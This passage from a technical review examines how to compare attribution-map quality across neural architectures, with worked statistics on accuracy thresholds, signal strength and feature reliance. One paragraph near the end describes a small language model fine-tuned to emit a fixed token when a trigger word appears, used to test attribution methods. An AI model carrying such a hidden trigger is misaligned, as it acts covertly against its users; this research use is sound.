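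Bilodeau and colleagues tested the last possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. But the image test concerned how the output responds when a single pixel changes by up to a tenth of its range. A map could fail that test and still place most of its importance on the right shape, so these results don't predict low scores on XAI-TRIS.

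Gradients have the opposite weakness. Consider $f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$, which never differs from a straight line by more than 0.001. Its gradient, $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. Integrated Gradients from 0 to 1 gives almost exactly 1, which is the sensible answer. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is uninformative about a model's predictions elsewhere if the model may have such wiggles, but becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Similarly, they find that SHAP is informative for decision trees only if the depth of the trees is limited.

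These theorems explain why problems may appear once a model is no longer linear, but they don't rank the non-linear architectures. Large enough MLPs and CNNs are both flexible enough for the impossibility result to apply, so experiments are needed to show which gives better maps after training.

### Different architectures or one changed property

One way to study architecture is to compare a few very different networks. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues compared one MLP with one CNN. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on one CNN and seven kinds of vision transformer. This design covers the networks people actually use and can reveal large differences, but it can't isolate their causes. The XAI-TRIS networks shared a training recipe, but the MLP probably had about 50 times as many parameters as the CNN. Nishankar and colleagues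 used the same images, preprocessing and metrics throughout, but one of their transformers, DeiT, comes from a training method that uses a convolutional network as its teacher. A difference between DeiT and another transformer might come from that training.

Some attribution methods don't work on every architecture, which further limits the comparison. Attention Rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, worked on only one of the seven transformers and can't run on a CNN.

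The alternative is to keep one architecture and change a single property. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, started from ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers. They varied its depth and width, and removed its batch normalisation and then its remaining bias terms (the constants added in each layer). Changing one property at a time makes it easier to identify what caused a difference in results, and can keep accuracy nearly constant. Removing batch normalisation lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.8%, whereas the three architectures compared in the same study ranged from 71.6% to 81.4%.

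Even so, changing one property often changes others. Going from 18 to 152 layers raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.3% and added parameters. Batch normalisation contains bias terms, so removing it also removes them, and Hesse and colleagues could not tell which of the two changes mattered. The results also apply only to the family tested, so an experiment on the depth of ResNets gives little information about transformers.

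Both designs need several trained copies of each network. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of 0.52 between attribution maps from copies that differed only in their random seed, although all the networks performed well. With one copy of each architecture, a difference that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Hesse and colleagues found that their scores hardly changed with the seed, but they varied the seed only while fine-tuning pretrained networks.

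### A worked choice for a small study

Suppose a small team wants to know whether local filters improve the recovery of planted shapes in 64 by 64 images. It could use the linear, XOR and moved-and-rotated tasks, each with white and smoothed noise, and combine the two designs:

| Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8,194 | control, on the linear task only |
| Small MLP (three hidden layers of 17 units) | 70,297 | same size as the CNN |
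| Large MLP (hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units) | 1,090,114 | effect of size |
| CNN | 69,570 | local filters |
| CNN with average pooling | 69,570 | effect of the type of pooling |
| CNN with softplus | 69,570 | effect of smoothness |

The CNN has four blocks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each pooling step halves the grid's width and height, so units in the last block receive input from enough of the image to compare the two shapes in XOR. Using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, tests whether ReLU's sudden changes in gradient harm the maps. Neither variant changes the number of parameters.

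The team should use only attribution methods that work on all six models, such as the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They would have to report Grad-CAM separately for the CNNs. The small MLP may be too narrow to learn the moved shapes. If so, the team should leave it out of that task, since there would be no learned features for a map to recover.

With ten seeds, this comes to 320 trained networks: 20 for logistic regression and 300 for the other five models. Training took Clark and colleagues between 3 and 20 minutes per network, so training all 320 should take roughly 16 to 107 hours on one similar graphics processor, plus the time to compute the maps. If the CNN's maps score higher than those of both MLPs, and the two MLPs score about the same, the number of parameters probably doesn't explain the CNN's advantage. If the two MLPs differ from each other as much as they differ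 from the CNN, the team can't attribute the difference to the CNN's local filters.

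## Training the models to comparable accuracy

An attribution map can recover a feature only if the model has learned it. Logistic regression, for example, stays at 50% accuracy on the XOR task, so a bad attribution map for that model is no evidence against the attribution method. Testers therefore set an accuracy threshold, the minimum test accuracy a model must reach before they score its maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the same reason in a review of tests on graph neural networks, noting that if a network performs poorly, its training may be at fault.

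An accuracy threshold also excludes models that have not learned the relevant features but whose maps highlight them anyway. In *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added bright artificial lesions to brain scans and computed maps for a network with random weights. The network was right half the time, as expected from guessing. Yet LRP, Gradient SHAP and several other methods gave the lesions more importance than the rest of the brain, probably because the lesions were brighter. The plain gradient did not highlight them.

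The exact accuracy threshold is a convention. With 2,000 test images, a network that guesses will usually score between 48% and 52%, so even 55% would show that a network had learned something. Clark and colleagues required 80% in XAI-TRIS, and some time-series tests require 95%. A higher threshold requires networks to use more of the available signal, but testers then have to make the task easier or discard more networks. On XOR, 80% also happens to exceed 75%, the highest accuracy a model can reach by adding separate contributions from the two shapes.

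### How XAI-TRIS sets the signal strength

Clark and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and varied the signal strength of the data, $\alpha$. They generated each of the 12 combinations of task and background at 20 values of $\alpha$, trained ten copies of each network, and averaged their test accuracy. They then chose a value at which every architecture suited to the task averaged at least 80%, and trained five copies of each for the main experiment.

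Each dataset had 36,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 2,000 test images. Clark and colleagues trained the networks for 500 passes through the data and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. Choosing the weights this way limits overfitting, which can lead a network to rely on chance patterns in the background.

The average test accuracies (%) were:

| Task | Model | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
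|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic regression | 89.7 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Linear | MLP | 87.9 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| Linear | CNN | 90.1 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Multiplicative | MLP | 85.8 | 89.2 | 91.2 |
| Multiplicative | CNN | 100.0 | 98.5 | 91.3 |
| Moved and rotated | MLP | 88.9 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Moved and rotated | CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | MLP | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| XOR | CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

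The signal has to be strong enough for the weakest architecture, so the others can end up far above the threshold. On the multiplicative task with white noise, the MLP misclassified about one image in seven and the CNN almost none, yet both passed. In the published version of the paper, Clark and colleagues note that hitting exactly 80% is difficult and that earlier studies found that accuracy affects the quality of maps. In six of the 12 combinations, however, the MLP and the CNN were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, so these combinations give the fairest comparisons of the two architectures in that respect.

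The CNN is sometimes less accurate than the MLP. In the 8 by 8 pixel version of the benchmark, the MLP reached 93.6% accuracy on the multiplicative task with white noise, while the CNN reached only 83.1%. Clark and colleagues found that in this version logistic regression produced the best maps, followed by the MLP and then the CNN, except on the moved and rotated shapes. But the CNN was also less accurate than the MLP on every task where its maps were worse, so its greater complexity may not be the reason for the worse maps. Accuracy can't explain the exception, because with smoothed noise the CNN's maps of the moved shapes were better than the MLP's for most methods, even though the CNN reached only 88.8% accuracy and the MLP reached 99.9%.

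Three attribution methods, including PatternNet and PatternAttribution, required rebuilding the networks in different software. The CNN had trouble learning XOR in that software under seemingly equivalent settings, so Clark and colleagues left out those three methods for the CNN on XOR.

### How a strong signal affects the maps

Raising the signal until every network passes makes the shapes far more visible in some tasks than in others. In the linear task with white noise, the shape is almost invisible because it changes each pixel by only about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation. In the moved-and-rotated task, the change is roughly ten standard deviations near the middle of the shape, which makes it easy to see. Both figures follow from the values of $\alpha$ and the way XAI-TRIS scales its images.

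Moved shapes need a stronger signal because they can appear in thousands of places. If the signal were as weak as in the linear task, random noise would often resemble a T or an L somewhere in the image. At the chosen strength, the CNN averaged 100% while the MLP still made errors, so the images were probably much clearer than the CNN needed.

The CNN's maps scored very well on the moved shapes, but Clark and colleagues write that these results "may be taken with a pinch of salt" because the shapes stand out so much. One of their controls supports this caution. It used the input image itself as an attribution map, without any model, and its precision was generally higher on tasks with a stronger signal.

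Their later watermark study supports the same conclusion. The methods gave the watermark much less importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright parts of the image as small numbers instead of large ones. The image contains the same information either way, so a method that only recovered learned features should not depend so much on the encoding.

### How much a network can ignore and still pass

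A simple model shows how little 80% accuracy guarantees. Suppose $n$ pixels carry the signal. Each has an average of $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. All the pixels are equally informative, so the best classifier adds them up and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. For the positive class, the sum has an average of $n\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$. The probability that it comes out positive is

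$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{n\mu}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The other class gives the same result by symmetry.

If 256 pixels give 90% accuracy, then $16\,\mu/\sigma = 1.28$, so $\mu/\sigma = 0.08$. The accuracy with fewer pixels follows:

| Informative pixels used | $\sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma$ | Accuracy |
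|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.28 | 90% |
| 128 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 110 | 0.84 | 80% |
| 64 | 0.64 | 74% |

A network can therefore pass without using 146 of the 256 informative pixels (57%). With a stronger signal, it would need even fewer pixels. If all 256 together gave 99% accuracy, 34 would be enough for 80%.

The linear task with white noise fits this model well, except that its 512 or so informative pixels belong to two shapes. Since the shapes and the noise have the same overall magnitude before mixing, the best possible accuracy is

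$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{4096}{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.40) \approx 92\%$$

at $\alpha = 0.03$. The three trained models came close, with 87.9% to 90.1%. A network that used only the top left corner would have half of the signal. This divides 1.40 by $\sqrt{2}$ and gives a best possible accuracy of 84%, so the network could pass without using the L at all. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes the same shortcut in graph networks.

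Networks with equal accuracy can still use different pixels. Two networks that each use a different half of the 256 pixels both get 82%, and correct attribution maps for them would highlight no pixels in common. Small differences in accuracy can also accompany large differences in what the networks use, especially near 100%. If using all 256 pixels gives 99.9% accuracy, using 145 of them still gives 99%. The MLP and the CNN both scored at least 99.9% on XOR, but they may still have used quite different parts of the shapes.

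The formula assumes independent noise, so it does not apply to smoothed backgrounds or photographs.

### Matching accuracy in a brain-scan experiment

*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) is the published version of the brain-scan study. It went beyond an accuracy threshold and repeated the comparison on networks with similar accuracy. The researchers used slices of MRI scans from about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to identify which.

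All the networks had the same architecture, VGG-16, a CNN with 16 layers of weights. They differed in their pre-training, the training on another task that gives a network its starting weights. One set of starting weights came from training on ImageNet, and the other came from training to distinguish male from female subjects using brain slices without lesions.

Oliveira and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on the lesion task to five degrees. VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers. At the lowest degree, they retrained only the first block and kept the pre-trained weights in the others. At the next, they retrained the first two blocks, and so on up to the whole network. They used 15 random seeds for each combination of version and degree, for a total of 150 networks.

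For each combination, they kept the most accurate networks (three according to the text, five according to the figure captions). They scored the maps on the 2,371 test images that all these networks classified correctly. For an image whose lesions covered $n$ pixels, the score was the share of the $n$ highest-ranked pixels that lay inside the lesions.

Map quality rose with accuracy, and the correlation was above 0.9 for almost every combination of attribution method and pre-training. But each correlation seems to use only five averages, one per degree of fine-tuning, and the least fine-tuned networks were far less accurate than the rest. Retraining more layers could also improve accuracy and maps separately, so the correlation does not prove that higher accuracy produces better maps.

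In this first comparison, the ImageNet networks were more accurate, with the best close to 100%. But their maps were much worse for Deconvolution and somewhat worse for Guided Backpropagation, two methods that alter the gradient as it passes back through the ReLU units. When Oliveira and colleagues had retrained only one or two blocks, the ImageNet networks had worse maps for every method.

For the second comparison, they selected networks with an accuracy of about 90%. Oliveira and colleagues list their average accuracies and learning rates in the 2023 version:

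| Blocks retrained | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, brain scans | Learning rate, ImageNet | Learning rate, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.6% | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 89.8% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 89.4% | 87.8% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The networks with one retrained block never reached 90%, so the first row is not a matched comparison.

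The ImageNet networks matched for accuracy produced much worse maps than the best ImageNet networks, while the maps of the networks pre-trained on brain scans stayed about the same. Pre-training on brain scans now gave better maps consistently for every attribution method. In the first comparison, the higher accuracy of the ImageNet networks had hidden part of their disadvantage.

Oliveira and colleagues suggest that networks pre-trained on ImageNet still contain representations of objects such as cats and dogs, which disturb methods that pass activations backwards through the network. Matching the networks on accuracy may also have contributed, because the best ImageNet networks were close to 100% and the ones at 89% were therefore unusually poor for their group. The networks pre-trained on brain scans were probably closer to their normal level. The learning rates also differed by a factor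 of two to four.

The networks in the brain-scan experiment all had the same architecture, so pre-training and fine-tuning alone produced large differences between their attribution maps at nearly equal accuracy. In a comparison of a pre-trained CNN with a pre-trained transformer, such differences could be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

Other data show a weaker link between accuracy and map quality. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) evaluates 11 networks on chest X-rays and pet photographs. Pre-training usually improved the predictions, but it did not consistently make the maps match the masks of the diseased area or the animal more closely. Some networks predicted well even though their maps had almost no precision. Those maps weren't necessarily wrong, because the networks may have used real cues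 outside the masks. In one of the X-ray datasets, the masks cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would have a precision of about 1.4%. Among large image networks, accuracy and map quality can even be negatively correlated.

### Scoring only correctly classified images

XAI-TRIS and the brain-scan study both score maps only on images that all the networks classify correctly. When a network misclassifies an image, it may have missed the planted feature, in which case the map should not highlight that feature. Using the same images for every network also prevents differences in the images from affecting the comparison.

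The disadvantage is that the remaining images are easier than average. In the pixel example, the sum divided by its standard deviation has an average of $z = \sqrt{n}\,\mu/\sigma$ when measured in the direction of the correct class. Keeping only the correctly classified images raises this average to

$$z + \frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For a network with 80% accuracy, the average rises from 0.84 to 1.19, as if the signal were 42% stronger. For one with 99% accuracy, it rises by only about 1%.

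When a test scores only the images that both a weak and a strong network classify correctly, the weak network's errors cause most of the exclusions. On the multiplicative task with white noise, the MLP's errors exclude at least 14% of the images. If all five copies of the MLP must classify an image correctly, and their errors are independent, more than half of the images are excluded. The MLP's attribution maps are then never scored on the images it misclassifies, which may make the two architectures look more alike than they are.

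The effect of selecting images on the scores also depends on the attribution method. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every image, so selecting images can't change it. Input times gradient includes the noise in each pixel, so it may look better on images where the noise happened to push the model's output towards the correct class.

Larger prediction errors do not necessarily come with less consistent maps. In a study of AI-generated pictures, Re Depaolini and Hasson found only weak, non-significant correlations between the size of an image's prediction error and the consistency of its maps. But a map can be consistent and still be wrong, so prediction errors could still bias tests with known answers.

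Testers can check how much the selection matters by scoring several groups of images separately. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, scored attribution maps for a network that answers questions about pictures. They used only correctly answered questions, and reported a separate score for those where the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. A score for misclassified images would also be useful, since engineers often use attribution maps to find out why a prediction went wrong.

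### Ways to equalise accuracy

Testers can make networks comparable in four ways:

| Approach | Procedure | Remaining difference in accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keep every network above, say, 80% | Up to 20 points | Large gaps between architectures |
| Narrow band | Keep networks between, say, 88% and 90% | Up to 2 points | Discarded networks or altered training |
| Exact matching | Pair networks with the same test accuracy | None on the test set | Many networks without a partner |
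| Statistical adjustment | Keep all networks and estimate the effect of accuracy | Any, but the calculation allows for it | Assumptions about how accuracy affects the score |

An accuracy threshold is enough to show that an attribution method fails on networks that have learned the task, but it is too loose for ranking architectures when their accuracies differ by as much as 14 points.

A narrow band is better for that purpose, but it may require testers to hold back the stronger architecture. For example, a CNN that could reach 100% has to stop training early to stay at 86%, so a partly trained CNN is compared with a fully trained MLP. Changing the learning rate, as Oliveira and colleagues did, can also change which features the network learns.

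Matching the models' accuracies exactly has little advantage over matching them to within a narrow band. With 2,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so two networks with the same measured accuracy may still differ by a point or more on new images. Finding exactly matched pairs also requires training many more networks.

Statistical adjustment uses all of them. If $A$ is the test accuracy, $a$ is the accuracy at which the tester wants to compare the architectures, and $C$ is 1 for a CNN and 0 for an MLP, a simple version is

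$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 (A - a) + \beta_3 C (A - a) + \text{error}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the difference between the architectures at accuracy $a$, and $\beta_3$ lets accuracy matter more for one architecture than for the other. This may be necessary because, in the brain-scan results, lower accuracy went with much worse maps for one kind of pre-training and hardly any change for the other.

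The adjustment is only trustworthy if the two architectures' accuracies overlap. When every MLP is near 86% and every CNN is at 100%, there are no data on how the two compare at 93%, and the formula just extends a straight line into the gap. Accuracy is also a poor scale near 100%, as the pixel example showed. A tester could use the test loss instead, because it still distinguishes networks that make no errors.

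Whether to equalise accuracy depends on the question. An engineer choosing between an MLP and a CNN should compare their attribution maps without adjusting for accuracy, because choosing the CNN also brings its higher accuracy. A researcher testing whether convolution itself interferes with an attribution method should remove the part of the difference between the models' maps that comes from accuracy.

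### Fixing accuracy or fixing signal strength

XAI-TRIS uses the same signal strength for all architectures within a task and background, so differences in the images do not affect its comparisons between architectures. But the signal strength varies across tasks. If attribution maps are better for moved shapes than for fixed ones, the cause may be the task or the stronger signal used for moved shapes.

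Clark and colleagues mention that the signal strength could instead be fixed for all tasks and backgrounds. This would make the shapes equally conspicuous, but no single value suits every task. At the strength used for the linear task, networks would probably stay close to chance on the moved shapes, leaving no learned features to recover. The strength used for the moved shapes would make the linear task trivial, and a network could solve it while ignoring most of the informative pixels.

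A tester could also set the signal strength separately for each architecture, so that all of them reach 90% accuracy without stopping any network early. But the MLP then gets clearer images than the CNN, and clearer images tend to produce better maps.

Running the test at several signal strengths would let the team compare the architectures both on the same images and at the same accuracy. If the CNN's maps are better only on the same images, its higher accuracy may be the reason. If they are also better at the same accuracy, where the CNN's images contain fainter shapes than the MLP's, neither accuracy nor signal strength can explain the advantage. The small study from the previous section needed 320 trained networks and roughly 16 to 107 hours of training. Five signal strengths would raise this to 1,600 networks and 80 to 535 hours.

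## Checking which features each model uses

Two networks can be equally accurate and use different features, so an attribution map that misses the planted pattern may still describe its network correctly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when given only the objects near the edges, but it did no better than guessing when given only the central objects. A correct map for this network leaves the centre blank, and would score poorly if a tester counted every planted object as ground truth.

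With one image per class, the network did not have to use the centre. The same problem occurs in a more realistic dataset. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. The benchmark's designers had argued that a correct map should highlight only the background, because their own network did well on backgrounds alone. The new network did well on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together, so its accuracy did not show which of them a map should highlight.

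### When accuracy proves reliance

Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making the original features less useful. They take photographs of two bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They then change the image according to the new label, for instance by adding a watermark if the new label is positive. A network that ignores the watermark can at best recognise the species perfectly, and the species now agrees with the label only a fraction $r$ of the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

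$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

The term $1-r$ applies when $r$ is below 0.5, where the network does best by predicting the opposite of the original label. At $r = 0.5$, the species gives no information about the label, so the limit is 50%.

A network whose expected accuracy is above $p^*$ must use the watermark or its absence. On a finite test set, a network that ignores the watermark can also exceed $p^*$ by luck. With $N$ test images, the probability that it reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more is at most

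$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

The bird test sets had 100 images per species, so $N = 200$. At $r = 0.5$, a network without the watermark would reach 95% accuracy (190 correct answers) with a probability of about $10^{-44}$. At $r = 0.8$, it would reach 85% accuracy with a probability of about 4%, so that accuracy is weak evidence, especially if someone trains many networks and reports the best. With 2,000 test images, the probability of the same accuracy would be below one in a hundred million.

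Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of similar species and one of five image changes: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They set $r = 0.5$ and altered only the images with a positive label. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Only the change carried information about the label, so they expected about 100% of the importance in the maps to fall on the altered region.

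No method did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of importance on regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. A pixel inside the region received roughly three times as much importance as one outside. Maps also revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the network could infer the label from either. As accuracy rose during training, the share of importance on the altered region rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

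Expecting 100% is probably too strict for some of these changes. A network may detect that a region is blurred or too bright by comparing it with the rest of the image, in which case the surrounding pixels matter too. Pixels outside the region can also shift the network's score without changing the predicted class. Attribution maps explain the score, but accuracy depends only on the predicted class. Neither point explains why the maps reveal a watermark's presence better than its absence.

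For $r$ above 0.5, the species becomes useful again, so a network can divide its reliance. Zhou and colleagues worked out how much credit the altered region should get under the rule that SHAP borrows from game theory. Let $a$ be the accuracy with a given set of features. A near-perfect network gets 1 with the altered region, 0.5 with nothing and at most $r$ with the original features alone. The credits are

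$$v_{\text{altered}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a_{\text{original}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{original}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{\text{original}} - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big]$$

These add up to one half, so the altered region's share is at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's share fell clearly as $r$ rose for watermarks, but not for the other changes.

Zhou and colleagues used one architecture in their image experiments but compared two kinds of text model on beer reviews. They assigned the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, but only 8.6% of its total attention weight was on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Rationale models, which select some words and pass only those to a classifier, selected the articles almost perfectly in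 most settings. When half of each review contained uninformative articles, these models sometimes selected those too.

### Does 99% accuracy mean that the network uses the shape?

In XAI-TRIS it does, because the backgrounds are independent of the label and $p^*$ is 50%. However, the network may use only part of the shape, and it may also use some of the background.

The inference fails when something besides the shape also predicts the label, as the watermark did in the 2026 study by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, where 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. A network that used only the watermark would rank a random dog above a random cat in 64% of pairs and tie in another 32%, for an AUROC of 0.80. The trained networks scored higher, so they must have used the animals themselves. Their high score does not prove that they used the watermark too, since networks trained without one did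 almost as well. The only proof was that their performance dropped once the watermark stopped predicting the class.

*XAI-Units* has a similar test with two architectures, a CNN with about 1 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 2 million. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every combination of object, colour and background is equally common. In the imbalanced version, some objects appear more often on particular backgrounds. The table gives averages over five training runs, with importance measured by Integrated Gradients:

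| Network | Backgrounds | Accuracy | Importance on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | balanced | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| CNN | imbalanced | 92.5% | 53.1% |
| Vision transformer | balanced | 81.8% | 67.5% |
| Vision transformer | imbalanced | 95.8% | 49.1% |

Both networks were more accurate when the background helped, and their maps assigned less importance to the object. Higher accuracy here probably went with less reliance on the object, although it is usually taken as a sign of more reliance.

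The gap between the architectures on balanced backgrounds is harder to interpret. The paper suggests that the transformer lacks a CNN's built-in preference for combining nearby pixels. It may therefore have picked up chance patterns in the backgrounds, in which case its maps are right. But if it used the object, as the CNN did, its maps are wrong. Nobody set in advance which features these trained networks would use, so the maps alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

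### Networks built to use known features

A stricter approach is to set the weights by hand. The main network of Zhang and colleagues counts the pixels of several preset colours and predicts the most common one. It first needs to detect whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

This is 1 if $x$ exceeds $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two such detectors identify a single number $n$, and three of those identify a colour $(R, G, B)$:

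$$I_n(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>n-1}(x) - I_{>n}(x)\big), \qquad C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

$C$ is 1 only if all three colour values match. Convolutional layers then add up the matches for each colour. The resulting network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in size to a small trained CNN. Every pixel in the coloured patches counts equally, and the background doesn't count.

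Zhang and colleagues scored maps by how much of their importance fell on the right pixels and how many of the right pixels were highlighted. Integrated Gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the background's colour, a very dark grey. This is because each pixel's attribution contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the pixel's value minus the baseline's, which is zero on the background only if the baseline matches it. Occlusion had the same problem. LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often marked evidence for a class as evidence against it, or the reverse.

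They also built a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may. This made a common test of attribution methods less accurate. The test adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the output. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.42 for the original network, but 0.02 for the unpredictable one.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, kept the trained weights and cut connections instead. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, ran the convolutional layers on each one separately, and gave each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. Each head's scores therefore depended on only one photograph, so any importance that an attribution method assigned to the other three was a mistake,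 whatever the network had learned.

The gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients put almost no importance on the disconnected photographs. Grad-CAM did worse. When Rao and colleagues placed photographs of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid before weighting the feature maps, so it loses information about which part is connected. The results were similar for seven CNNs, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

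Gradient methods pass this test easily because the gradient of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. On ordinary grids, where all four photographs could affect the output, the same methods placed almost as much positive importance outside the relevant photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues call their test necessary but not sufficient, since it cannot check the map within the connected photograph. LRP also passed, but Rao and colleagues showed that it can highlight pixels that have no influence when it is applied to an equivalent network.

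The usual objection to such networks is that they differ from the ones people use. *XAI-Units* allows a partial check, because it pairs hand-built networks for tabular data with trained MLPs on the same tasks. These are some of the average squared errors of the attribution scores:

| Task | Method | Hand-built | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| One feature cancels another | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
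| One feature cancels another | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Logical OR | Input times gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| A value of zero carries information | Input times gradient | 11.899 | 0.953 |

The objection has some merit, since two of the methods look much worse on some hand-built networks than on trained ones. In the cancellation task, the hand-built network pushes a ReLU unit into its flat part, so both features have a gradient of zero and get no credit. The paper suggests that trained networks spread the calculation over several units, which lets some of the gradient through. But the comparison is imperfect, because the answer key describes the hand-built network exactly and the trained one only approximately.

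Hand-built networks are more useful for exposing errors than for estimating how often those errors occur in practice. They exposed one in Captum, a widely used software library, whose version of the DeepLIFT method gave large scores to inputs that could not affect the prediction. The error disappeared after the *XAI-Units* team applied the method's normalisation step to the scores before the softmax.

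*XAI-Units* fine-tuned a small language model to answer with a fixed token whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. In the more reliable of two versions, removing one word at a time assigned all the importance to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it only about 4%. The fine-tuned model is much closer to one in real use, but the trigger is the only feature its designers know it uses.

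### Equally accurate models compared

Few studies directly measure how reliance on features differs between kinds of model. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) did so for tabular data in *CASHomon Sets*. They collected models whose prediction error was within 5% of the best model's. These came from several classes, including decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks and linear models. For each model, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test data and recorded how much the predictions got worse. This method doesn't use attribution maps, so errors in a map cannot cause the differences it finds between models.

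In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, a feature based on the number of prior offences had almost no importance in some decision trees and the highest importance in others. In most models from the mixed collection, it was between 25% and 60% as important as the model's top feature. The spread also differed between model classes. Ewald and colleagues found such differences on every dataset they examined, though their size varied.

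The contrast may come partly from differences in accuracy, because the decision trees and the mixed collection had different reference models. Shuffling can also produce impossible combinations of values, because several yes-or-no features in COMPAS are based on the same count of prior offences. Planted images avoid this problem because a tester can change them and still have the kind of data the model is meant for.

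In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) compared attribution maps within a single model class, using models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. For each of 100 splits of the data, Bensmail fitted logistic regression with 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strongly and weakly regularised models both had an average accuracy of about 98%, differing by only 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 splits for the strongly regularised models, but in none for the weakly regularised ones. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly regularised models and in 87 for the weakly regularised ones.

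Analysts often average the maps from all the settings they try. In Bensmail's simulations of this practice, the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest fitted model. The closest model depended mainly on where the analyst had centred the range of settings (rank correlation 0.92).

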